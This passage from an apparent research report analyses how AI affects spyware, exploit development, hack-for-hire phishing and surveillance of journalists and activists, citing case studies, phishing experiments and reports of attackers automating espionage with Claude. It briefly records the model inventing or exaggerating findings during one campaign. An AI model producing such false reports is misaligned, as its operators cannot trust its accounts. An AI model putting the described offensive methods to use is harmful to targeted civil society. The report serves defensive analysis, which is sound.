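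It is also unclear how much human work went into the five October attacks. Anthropic describes "little human involvement" after the first instructions, but The Hacker News points out that the company doesn't break down what people did at each step. An analyst estimating a vendor's savings needs this breakdown, because the saving would be very large if an expert spent an hour on each attack but could be modest if an expert spent a month choosing targets and fixing failed attempts.

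### A zero-day that criminals developed with AI

Laboratory results also don't show whether attackers can use AI in this way. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. An attacker who already had a valid username and password could use it to skip two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

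The Atlantic Council's article mistakenly describes the flaw as a way past two-factor authentication across Google's products. The mistake is important for civil society because many journalists and activists rely on two-factor authentication to protect their Gmail accounts.

Google has high confidence that AI helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. It bases this on the structure and content of the code, which included an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

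The flaw was also unlike those that spyware vendors mostly rely on. The developer had written in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, so the program ran as written without crashing, and conventional testing tools mostly look for crashes. Google considers language models especially good at noticing such mistakes, because they can compare what the code does with what its developer apparently intended. The case is therefore evidence of AI helping criminals with a logic error in a web tool, but it is little evidence about memory corruption on an iPhone.

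Attackers have since gone further, and the ability to get AI to do this work no longer seems limited to well-intentioned researchers. By November, Google had observed an AI framework autonomously turning flaws into working attacks in real intrusions, as Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*. Google also saw state-linked and criminal groups increasingly adopting such systems to speed up their operations.

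### Would cheaper exploits spread spyware?

The Atlantic Council's article predicts that AI will spread spyware in three ways. Moderately skilled vendors already in the market will be able to do more business. New vendors will need less capital to enter. More kinds of attacker will be able to use spyware, because AI automates some of the expertise needed to operate it.

The first prediction is the most plausible. Established vendors have the experts to check a model's output, the private techniques that iVerify considers essential, and customers waiting for the result. The Atlantic Council adds that lower costs would make it harder to drive vendors out of business with sanctions. For example, NSO's accounts show that it lost $12 million in 2024. If its research budget was then about $50 million, cutting research costs by roughly a quarter would have eliminated the loss.

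NSO might keep its prices and licence limits unchanged and pass none of this saving on to its customers. Civil society could still be worse off if the saving kept a vendor from going bankrupt, because that vendor would continue to serve its existing customers.

The evidence that AI helps new spyware vendors is mixed. XBOW spent six days working with a public model, and its results suggest that a small company can now produce something that used to require a specialist team. But XBOW is a security company, so its success doesn't show that a group without security experts could do the same. A new spyware vendor would also need buyers and a steady supply of phone exploits. AI may help with the exploits, but the Atlantic Council doesn't estimate by how much.

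The third prediction has the weakest evidence. The Atlantic Council cites Coruna and DarkSword, two kits of iPhone exploits that have spread beyond the usual vendors, as proof that the effect already exists. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* reports that Coruna contains five complete exploit chains, and that a commercial surveillance operation, state-linked spies and criminals have all used it. The kits show that more attackers can now hack iPhones, but not that AI is the reason, because attackers can buy or copy a finished kit.

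AI also adds little expertise that customers of established spyware vendors need, since a zero-click attack with Pegasus already required almost none. The obstacles for a government without spyware are more likely to be money, export licences and a vendor's willingness to sell. The Atlantic Council says AI might reduce demand for commercial spyware by helping governments build their own tools. The market could then shrink while more governments became able to hack phones.

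### What defenders gain

Phone makers can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They hold the full source code of their own products, they can fix a flaw on hundreds of millions of devices at once, and several of them got Mythos Preview before the public had anything comparable. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. By October, Google had fixed 62 serious Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported, 13 of which let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox.

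Each of these fixes matters more when the flaw is part of an exploit chain, because fixing one flaw can break the whole chain. Suppose a chain uses three flaws, and the phone maker has a 20% chance of finding and fixing each of them within a year. The chain has a 51% chance of still working after a year (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If AI doubles the maker's chance to 40% per flaw, that falls to 22%.

The vendor has to replace only the broken link each time. In this example it would have to replace 0.6 flaws a year on average before AI and 1.2 afterwards. If AI also halved the cost of replacing a flaw, the vendor's annual spending would be the same as before. The example is invented, but it shows why falling exploit costs don't necessarily mean cheaper spyware. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up the phone makers' work more than the vendors'.

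Makers can also remove whole types of flaw instead of hunting for individual flaws. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent many of the memory errors that spyware exploits depend on, and the Atlantic Council recommends moving operating systems and firmware to these languages faster. Rewriting old code takes time, so this protects future phones more than current ones. It also does little about logic errors, which Google considers language models especially good at finding. Attackers might therefore shift towards logic errors as memory errors become rarer.

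Hardware protections such as Memory Integrity Enforcement also make memory errors harder to exploit. Calif's success shows that these protections can fail, but they still raise a vendor's costs by requiring another flaw or a new technique. Only Apple's newest chips support Memory Integrity Enforcement, so a freelance reporter with a four-year-old iPhone doesn't have it.

Lockdown Mode is free and works on older phones. Attackers can't use a flaw in a feature that it turns off, whether a person or an AI found the flaw. It is therefore one of the few defences that should still work if the number of known flaws suddenly increases. Access Now saw signs of it blocking attacks in Jordan. Its protection is incomplete because the phone still has to run a browser and receive messages. Users also have to know about the setting and put up with the inconvenience.

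### Slow fixes

A maker can find a flaw with AI and still take months to fix it. The security company VulnCheck has tracked Glasswing's public results since April, and its November count is discouraging. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks it down:

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
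| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total in the public ledger | 7,349 |

By this count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic recorded almost 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes between early September and early November.

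The true rate is probably higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the count with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 629 flaws with a published fix, or about 12% of the 5,087 reported. The 629 include flaws whose maintainers never replied to the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, but even on Anthropic's figures, most reported flaws had no published fix.

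The ledger covers only open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. It leaves out what partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, far above the ledger's total. The 4% figure therefore doesn't measure how quickly Apple or Google fixes its phones, and the Chrome results suggest that a large company can work much faster. But phones contain open-source components, so some of the delay may still affect them.

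Much of the delay comes from human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic then began sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by November, and found that 19 weren't security flaws and the other six were minor. An attacker has an easier task, because they need only one working exploit and can ignore the rest of the list.

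Attackers don't seem to be making much use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck found that they had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring about mass attacks, which defenders tend to notice, but less so about spyware, since a vendor could use a flaw against a few dozen people without anyone finding out.

The duplicates may matter more to spyware vendors than the fixes. They rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck suspects that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait. If so, a vendor that stockpiles exploits would lose them sooner, but a second attacker could also find an unfixed flaw more easily. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*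 (2026). This could push maintainers to work faster, but if they miss the deadline, their flaws might be published before a fix is ready.

### Slow updates

A fix protects only the phones that install it. DarkSword worked against versions of iOS 18 found on hundreds of millions of iPhones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers discover zero-day DarkSword exploit chain in iOS 18* (2026). iVerify found that up to 25% of iPhone users were running a vulnerable version. Apple had to issue emergency fixes for old versions it no longer supported.

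Attackers keep using flaws after fixes are released. *Russia-Linked Hackers Hit iOS, Android Devices With Exploit Chains via Watering Holes* (Arghire, 2026) describes a large campaign against iPhones and Android phones in Europe and the United States, with most of its targets in Ukraine. The hackers used n-days, which are flaws that already have fixes, so an up-to-date phone should have been safe. Users of outdated phones only had to visit a website that the hackers had compromised for their phones to be infected.

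The evidence that AI helps attackers is more direct for known flaws (n-days) than for zero-days on phones. In one test that Cheng and colleagues report, models received a known browser flaw and its fix, and had to build an exploit. Mythos Preview achieved full control of the browser engine for 21 of 41 flaws, while almost every other model failed on all of them. This test closely resembles the position of an attacker who studies a new update to hack people who haven't installed it. Google also reports that a North Korean state group has used AI to test exploits for known flaws, building a collection that would be impractical to manage without AI.

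If exploits start to appear within days of a fix, people who update monthly will be exposed for most of each month. NSO's customers would gain little from this, since they already pay for exploits that work on up-to-date phones. Attackers who can't afford zero-days would gain more, and their easiest targets would be people with old phones and no IT support, which describes much of civil society.

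## Researching and deceiving the target

Language models seem most obviously useful to attackers for deceiving targets, and the NCSC forecast in 2024 that AI would help less-skilled hackers-for-hire more with deception than with any other task. But fluent writing helps attackers much only if their own writing was holding them back. Recent investigations show how much work it takes to deceive a wary journalist or researcher, and several experiments show which parts of that work AI makes easier.

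### A hack-for-hire campaign in Egypt and Lebanon

In April 2026, Access Now's *Hack-for-hire* exposed a spear-phishing campaign against two Egyptian critics of the government. Mostafa Al-A'sar is a journalist who spent nearly four years as a political prisoner and now lives in exile. Ahmed Eltantawy edited a weekly newspaper before entering parliament, and announced a run for president in 2023. The attackers tried and failed to take over the men's Apple and Google accounts in October 2023 and again in January 2024.

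Al-A'sar nearly lost an account. According to Access Now, he entered his password after a message that appeared to come from Apple, then saw an alert about a login from a distant location in Egypt. He stopped and asked for help. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in January a fake recruiter approached him about a job on LinkedIn, then emailed him a malicious link. He told CyberScoop that he was sceptical because his phone had been targeted before, when Egypt arrested him in 2018.

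A related attack succeeded on 19 May 2025, when the attackers took over the Apple account of a prominent Lebanese journalist, who has stayed anonymous. The Lebanese digital rights group SMEX investigated the case. The attackers intercepted both passwords and second-factor codes, and could take full control of an account about 30 seconds after the target submitted a password. Two more messages, on 21 and 22 May, failed. Access Now believes the same group was probably behind all three cases.

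*Beyond BITTER* (2026), by Lookout, a mobile security company that worked with Access Now, attributes the campaign with moderate confidence to a hack-for-hire operation tied to Bitter, an espionage group with suspected links to the Indian government. Nobody has identified the client. Mohammed Al-Maskati, who directs Access Now's help desk, told CPJ that the choice of targets, the technology and the cost strongly suggest a government was involved, though the researchers couldn't confirm this with technical evidence (*Egyptian, Lebanese journalists targeted in cyber attacks*, 2026).

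Eltantawy's case is unusual because he faced both expensive spyware and cheap phishing. Citizen Lab found that operators had targeted his phone with Intellexa's Predator spyware in 2021 and again between May and September 2023. The phishing began weeks later. Citizen Lab attributes the Predator attacks to the Egyptian authorities, but Access Now doesn't have enough evidence to say who ordered the phishing. If the same client ordered both, it could afford spyware and must have had another reason to use phishing. Perhaps the spyware had stopped working, or the client wanted his accounts as well as his phone.

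Ragheb Ghandour, a technologist at SMEX, told CPJ that hired phishing is also cheaper than spyware and harder to trace, and that growing scrutiny of spyware vendors gives clients a reason to switch. So sanctions that work against vendors may push some of their government customers towards phishing, the kind of attack that language models help with most.

The campaign is a useful but imperfect baseline. Lookout doesn't mention AI and traces the operation back to at least 2022, but chatbots were widely available by the time the two Egyptians were attacked. One success among three known victims also can't be read as a success rate, for the same reasons that forensic case counts can't be read as attack rates.

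### The patient deception of Keir Giles

*Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025) describes a much more laborious attack. In May 2025, someone posing as a US State Department official invited Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military, to a consultation. Over several weeks and at least ten exchanges, the attacker persuaded him to create and hand over app-specific passwords. These passwords, meant for older mail programs, gave the attacker access without a second login step. Google later spotted the attack and locked the accounts, but Giles suspects that the attacker had already taken material and will release a doctored version.

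The attacker prepared false identities and a forged official document, and never hurried Giles. The attacker adapted when a proposed date didn't suit him and helped him when he ran into technical trouble. Scott-Railton and colleagues think even a vigilant person would have been unlikely to notice anything wrong. Google attributes the attack to a Russian state-backed group, which its Threat Intelligence Group found targeting other prominent academics and critics of Russia between April and early June 2025, often after building extensive rapport.

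The attackers may have used AI. The first message was grammatical and fluent but somewhat generic, which Scott-Railton and colleagues take as a possible sign that a language model wrote it. This is weak evidence, since real officials also write fluent, generic English. Even if a model wrote the messages, someone had to decide what would seem normal to Giles and how long to wait.

### The work behind a convincing approach

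These cases required three kinds of labour that AI might replace. The first is background research. Access Now was struck by how much the attackers knew about the two Egyptians, and Giles was invited to a consultation, the kind of event he would expect to be invited to. The second is writing fluent Arabic or English, because clumsy wording makes a careful reader suspicious. The third is sustained conversation, which took weeks in Giles's case.

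The hacking also took technical work, which better writing doesn't reduce. Lookout and Access Now found hundreds of web domains that the hack-for-hire group had used since at least 2023, and someone had to run them.

Saving labour matters more when the attacker wants to reach many people. Suppose an approach like the one to Giles takes 25 hours, including the forged document. A state that badly wants his email will pay for 25 hours of work, so automating it changes little for him. But the same treatment for 500 lesser-known researchers would take 12,500 hours, or about seven people working full time for a year. Few attackers would pay for that, so AI could change the risk most for these lesser-known targets.

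### Experiments with AI-written phishing

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly students and others around universities, by offering a $5 gift card or donation. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, then randomly assigned them to four groups. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked a link, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. The AI's background research was accurate and useful for 88% of participants.

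The experiment was too small to establish its headline claim that AI had caught up with human experts. With about 25 people per group, the true difference between the experts and the AI could plausibly have been more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored a message to each person. The 12% figure is a weak comparison because the researchers had to tone down a real spam message until email providers stopped blocking it, so the group saw neither a typical spam message nor a good phishing email. The same results appeared in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), which makes them look more recent than they are.

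In a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university to send test emails to 7,741 employees as part of its security training. They compared generic and personalised messages, written by people and by AI.

| Message | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by an expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
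| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The published 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other three rates, it would be 10.4%.)

Generic messages worked almost equally well whether a person or an AI wrote them. Personalisation helped, but the expert, a senior researcher with experience of phishing, did it far better than the AI. The expert spent seven minutes on each email, while the AI took about 45 seconds and cost less than $0.03 per email.

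BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by one of the institutes behind the trial, reports that AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.4. That probably overstates the effect. Every employee who received a personalised email had some public information online, whereas most who received a generic one had none, and employees with and without such information may treat email differently. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to some employees with public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

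| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Averaged over the first three rows, the click rate for generic emails was about 6.8% when AI wrote them and 4.9% when a person did. Compared with these rates, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. This estimate is uncertain because each generic group in those rows had only about 100 people.

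The third row, which is the most relevant to well-known journalists, shows that personalisation made hardly any difference to the people with the largest public profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had more material, its emails kept fewer concrete details and had less to do with the person's actual work. This looks like a weakness of the models they used, which were small enough to run on their own hardware. Stronger models may not share it, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side trial.

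The university trained its staff regularly and had warned them that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably also lowered all the click rates. It let the emails past its spam filter, which would have raised the rates, but the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it separately.

The two experiments reached different results on whether AI matches a human expert. The 2024 study compared a leading commercial model with humans who didn't tailor their email to each recipient, while the 2026 trial compared a much weaker model with a human who did. Either the model's strength or the tailoring could explain the different results. AI may by now equal or beat an expert who has seven minutes to spend, but these experiments can't establish that because neither used a model close to the best of late 2026.

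### Beyond the click

A click is only the first step in an account takeover. Al-A'sar clicked and then typed in his password, and both experiments would have counted him as a success for the attackers. The attackers still didn't take over his account, because a second-factor alert made him suspicious and he knew whom to ask.

He was also warier than most participants in such studies. A journalist who has been to prison over his work has far more reason for suspicion than a student who has signed up for emails and a gift card. But journalists can't ignore strangers as easily as administrative staff can, because the next unexpected message may come from a source. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and researchers can't easily test this by attacking real activists.

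Some recent studies therefore measure opinions instead of behaviour. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites ethical concerns about testing messages on the individuals they target, and asks participants to rate how suspicious AI-written emails seem compared with real phishing emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) shows working people emails tailored to their jobs, and asks whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. These options separate people who would delete an email from people who would report it, which a click rate does not. But people who know they are judging an email may be more careful than they are when busy.

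One-message experiments also can't test the patient approach that worked on Giles. The closest evidence comes from research on romance scams, in which criminals build a relationship before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants talked for seven days with either a person or an AI. They trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007), and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. This is the strongest sign so far that AI could make attackers more likely to succeed with each target, as well as save them labour.

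That ratio does not apply directly to civil society. A study participant has very little to lose by complying with a request, whereas Giles had to change the security settings on his own accounts, and he could have phoned the State Department to check the request. The human operators may also have been less skilled or less motivated than a Russian intelligence officer working on a single target. Still, workers in scam compounds already handle dozens of conversations each, and the result suggests that an AI could take over much of that work without losing the victims' trust.

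Experiments don't measure what happens after a target reports an attack to a help desk. Investigators can then warn others and track down the attacker's other domains, as happened after Access Now shared its findings with Lookout. If each recipient has a 1% chance of reporting a message to someone who can investigate it, the chance of at least one report is 39% for a campaign against 50 people and 99% for one against 500. Sending more messages therefore makes exposure more likely, however well an AI writes them. But the attacker loses less than a spyware vendor would, because a new domain costs far less than a new exploit.

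### More targets or better success?

SaferAI's model distinguishes volume uplift from efficacy uplift. In an eight-hour day, the expert in the 2026 trial could write about 69 personalised emails, for an expected 17 or so clicks. The automated system could produce 640, for an expected 64. Volume uplift is therefore about 9.3 and efficacy uplift is about 0.4. The attacker gets nearly four times as many clicks, even though each message is less than half as likely to get one. Adding computers would raise the volume further.

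The result is different for a client with a fixed list. If a government wants access to the email of 50 particular people, the expert can write to all of them in under six hours and would probably get about 12 clicks. The AI would finish in 38 minutes but would probably get about five. Saving a few hours isn't worth losing seven clicks, so using AI makes sense here only if it is as good as the expert, and even then the main benefit is the time saved.

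The evidence that AI lets each operator reach more targets is much stronger than the evidence that it raises the success rate per target. A trial with thousands of recipients found large savings in time and money on research and writing. Whether AI raises the success rate depends on what it replaces. AI personalisation clearly improves on a generic message, but the experiments show no gain over a skilled person writing a single email to one target, and only the seven-day study suggests a gain over such a person in conversation.

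For hack-for-hire crews, this suggests that the most exposed targets are a middle group: people worth attacking but not worth an expert's time. Crews used to send them generic messages, if any, and could now send tailored ones for a few cents. Language may matter more than the experiments suggest, because both took place at universities and neither tested whether AI helps a crew write convincingly in a language its members don't speak. That help could benefit a South Asian group hired to deceive people in Cairo and Beirut more than any savings on messages in English.

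Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for attackers who target many people. The estimate comes from an economic model that assumes the attacker earns money from each additional victim. A government that reads a critic's email earns no money from it and must pay someone to do the reading. There is no public evidence yet of a hack-for-hire crew sending AI-tailored messages to hundreds of activists, though a crew that did so competently might be hard to distinguish from one with more staff.

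### Account defences

The most useful defences work however persuasive the message is. A passkey replaces the password with a secret stored on the user's device, which uses it only on the genuine website. A security key is a small physical device that provides much the same protection as part of a second login step. Someone fooled by a perfect copy of a login page then has no password or code to type into it. Ordinary codes are better than nothing, but attackers can intercept them within seconds, as the Lebanese case shows. Access Now recommends passkeys and security keys for this reason.

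Attackers have responded by looking for ways around the login page. Giles gave away a different kind of password, and the January attempt on Al-A'sar asked him to approve an application that the attackers controlled. Stronger logins can't stop a user from granting access. High-risk account programmes partly address this by restricting what users can approve and by telling the company that the user may face sophisticated attacks. Scott-Railton and colleagues think Google's version, the Advanced Protection Program, would help block attacks like the one on Giles. Microsoft, Proton, Apple and WhatsApp offer their own programmes or settings.

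Advice to look for spelling mistakes and awkward phrasing is now close to useless, because AI can write flawless messages. Checking through a separate channel still works. For example, a target can phone the sender's workplace on a number found independently and learn that the official who supposedly wrote the message doesn't exist.

AI can also screen messages for the target. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms. But the test contained only 18 legitimate emails, so a false-alarm rate of 10% could easily have gone unnoticed. At that rate, a reporter who gets 30 genuine messages a day from strangers would see three false warnings and might soon ignore all such warnings.

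Access Now's help desk operates around the clock in ten languages, but people have to contact it in time. The Lebanese journalist asked SMEX for help six days after losing the account, when much of the evidence was gone. Help desks also have limited specialist time. If AI let attackers send ten times as many tailored messages, the number of calls from worried people could rise almost as much, and a reply that used to take an hour might take days.

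### What small organisations can expect

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI is most dangerous to organisations that have neglected security. They say a shortage of skilled attackers, not of vulnerable victims, has kept the number of attacks down. Many firms with weak defences have avoided attack because they weren't worth an attacker's time. As AI lowers the cost of each additional attack, more of these firms become worth attacking.

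Their evidence of weak defences includes a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The figures for NGOs could be better or worse. Some NGOs that work on surveillance are very careful, while a three-person environmental group may have no one who has ever thought about security.

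The argument only partly fits NGOs. It depends on low commercial value having once offered some protection, but it never protected the best-known critics. Attackers had no prospect of a ransom from Eltantawy, yet someone attacked him with Predator and then with phishing. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to embolden attackers by making them harder to identify, but a group working for a government may have little to fear from the police in its client's country.

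The argument applies much better to people who interest a government only slightly, such as a local organiser, a junior researcher or the accountant of a small NGO. Until now, operators' limited time has partly protected them. Hacking their email may also be the easiest way to reach someone more prominent, since a message from a real colleague's account is more convincing than one from an invented recruiter.

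Firms often increase their security spending after a successful attack, according to Murphy and Stone. An NGO may not be able to do so, and better security afterwards doesn't help a source who was exposed in the first attack. An NGO can still use the cheapest protections. A passkey is free on a recent phone, and Advanced Protection takes a few minutes to set up. It is harder for a small organisation to get all its staff to use them on personal accounts, which it doesn't control.

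## Running the spyware and reading what it collects

Once spyware is on a phone, somebody has to keep the system working, and somebody has to read, translate and interpret what it collects, as they would with stolen email. Court testimony and a leak from Intellexa suggest that spyware vendors do much of the technical work, although vendors say that their government customers run everything themselves. AI could probably save more labour in reading the collected material than in running the spyware.

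### Who operates the spyware

A Pegasus customer did little more than enter a phone number. The Record reports that Ramon Eshkar, an NSO vice president, testified that the company obtained the WhatsApp accounts Pegasus used. NSO also set up and controlled all the servers that installed the spyware and delivered the stolen data to customers. Yaron Shohat called installation through WhatsApp "a matter for NSO and the system to take care of".

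Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, thinks NSO may therefore have access to the stolen data. NSO denies this, and the testimony doesn't settle the question, because a company can run servers that carry encrypted data it can't read. Either way, AI can save little labour at this stage.

The evidence about Intellexa is more direct. Amnesty International analysed a leaked training video from mid-2023, in which an instructor uses ordinary remote-desktop software to connect to a customer's Predator system. A colleague asks if it is a test system, and the instructor says it is a live "customer environment". The screen lists at least 10 apparent customers under code names. Logs show a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, along with the phone's internet address and software versions.

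The remote computer also had a login page open for what Amnesty International concludes was the customer's dashboard, where operators add targets and view stolen data. Someone had already used that computer to log in. Amnesty International concludes from this and other evidence that Intellexa staff could access the network that held victims' photos and messages. It saw no sign that the customer had approved the connection.

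The video doesn't show anyone reading a victim's messages, and Amnesty International cautions that Intellexa may not have had such access to every customer's system at all times. A vendor also needs some access to repair a complicated system. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, replied through a lawyer that he had committed no crime and operated no cyber system, but didn't answer the specific questions.

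Predator's customers normally have more to do than Pegasus's. Predator relies almost entirely on malicious links, so an operator has to get the target to open one or pay for a delivery system that opens it silently. Outside suppliers such as Discover-Tech do some of this work. Citizen Lab found Discover-Tech helping several vendors track and hack devices. AI might save Intellexa's support staff some time working out why an infection failed, but the leak contains no evidence that they used it for that.

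### The work of reading a phone

According to Intellexa's marketing material, Predator can collect encrypted chats, emails, call logs, contacts, photos, passwords and locations, and can switch on the microphone. This is far more material than an agency needs, and most of it presumably concerns everyday matters such as family and work.

Reading the 85,000 messages taken from the Polish politician Krzysztof Brejza would take about 236 hours at ten seconds each, or six weeks of full-time work. An analyst could search for keywords instead, but would miss anything people mentioned only indirectly or by a nickname. Audio takes even longer to review, because a microphone left on for eight hours a day records about 240 hours a month, and somebody has to listen to it or have it transcribed.

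Some of the work also requires scarce skills. An agency that watches exiles may need people who understand several languages and dialects. An analyst trying to identify a reporter's anonymous source may have to connect a nickname in a chat with a phone number and an appointment, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the people the reporter knows.

AI can now do at least some of this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, that analysed roughly 52,000 archived messages, more than half the size of Brejza's archive, and built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. In another case, a China-based operator who knew no Arabic used Anthropic's model, Claude, to hold conversations with people in Syria and translate their replies in real time. The same operator turned messages from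 more than 100 WhatsApp groups into structured records in Chinese.

Anthropic doesn't attribute any of that material to spyware. A Russian espionage operation in the same report is a closer match, because its operators used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They targeted government bodies, drone makers and think tanks, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied WhatsApp conversations in bulk, and their tools included the DarkSword iPhone exploits. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the stolen data came from phones.

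The best figures on time come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In one example, Claude spent two to six hours copying a stolen database, sorting it by intelligence value and writing a summary, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long a person would have taken to do the whole job, so we can't calculate the time saved. The figures may also not apply to what spyware collects, because a database is much tidier than ten years of family chats.

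### Would cheaper reading mean more people watched?

AI would probably let a government monitor more phones, but this is an inference. No published case compares how many phones a government monitored before and after it began to use AI.

Suppose a customer whose NSO licence covers 15 phones at a time keeps switching to new phones. It has to read what it collects from each one. The table assumes that each phone holds as many messages as Brejza's, that analysts read all of them, and that each analyst works 1,800 hours a year.

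| Time on each phone | Phones in a year | Hours of reading | Full-time analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 60 | 14,000 | 8 |
| One month | 180 | 42,500 | 24 |
| One week | 780 | 184,000 | 102 |

An agency with 24 analysts could therefore keep up with about 180 phones a year, limited by how much the analysts can read. If AI did three-quarters of the reading, the same analysts could handle about 730, with no change in the licence or the price of an infection.

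These numbers are too high for most cases, since analysts skip a lot and few people's archives are as large as Brejza's. The argument doesn't apply to a government that wants to follow the same 15 people all year. The argument applies more strongly to stolen mailboxes, because phishing has no licence cap. An agency could also go back to material it stole years ago and never had time to read, which would harm people without any new attack.

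Some evidence supports this. Anthropic found that a Chinese intelligence unit monitoring religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. An Iranian unit analyzed about 155,000 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. But both units relied largely on social media and other open sources, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people either one investigated before using AI.

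Anthropic also argues that lower costs make marginal targets worth attacking. But its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. These claims can both be true if governments target the same communities but more people within them. For example, an agency that has always watched the leaders of an exile group might start watching its ordinary members.

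Models' mistakes may not limit this much. In the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, an error an attacker discovers by trying them. But if a model wrongly identifies someone as a reporter's source, the agency may never discover the mistake and may arrest that person. Governments that need evidence a court will accept have a reason to check, but many governments that spy on journalists don't need such evidence.

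### AI in reported operations

Several companies have published accounts of real attackers using AI. Anthropic can see how people use Claude. WithSecure (2026), a Finnish security company, tracked a Russia-linked group it calls GREYVIBE. Cisco's threat research team, Talos, analysed logs of AI use that attackers had left on computers. The table includes the cases most relevant to governments and civil society.

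| Actor | Targets | Work attributed to AI | Errors or failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 (Anthropic) | About 30 companies and government agencies | 80–90% of tactical work | Only a handful of confirmed intrusions; exaggerated and invented findings |
| GREYVIBE, active since at least August 2025 (WithSecure) | Ukrainian military, government and businesses; some European organisations | Some work in every phase; no percentage | Design flaws in its malware let researchers watch it for months |
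| Russian espionage operation, 2026 (Anthropic) | More than 20 organisations, including think tanks | Some work at every stage; no percentage | No AI errors described |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 (Anthropic) | 42 organisations linked to European politics, including media and think tanks | Reconnaissance, code review and tool-building; no percentage | Internal access confirmed at only 14 |
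| Consultant for Mali's state intelligence service (Anthropic) | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Most of the software engineering | No AI errors described |
| Mostly criminals, in separate cases (Cisco Talos) | Websites, apps and their users | From help with coding to running attacks; no overall share | Broken features, failed attacks and repairs to the AI's own mistakes |

The 80–90% figure is the only estimate of AI's share of a whole operation. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of activity, so it describes how much of the tactical work Claude did, not how much work the group saved. Claude made thousands of requests at peak, but human hackers might have achieved the same result with far fewer.

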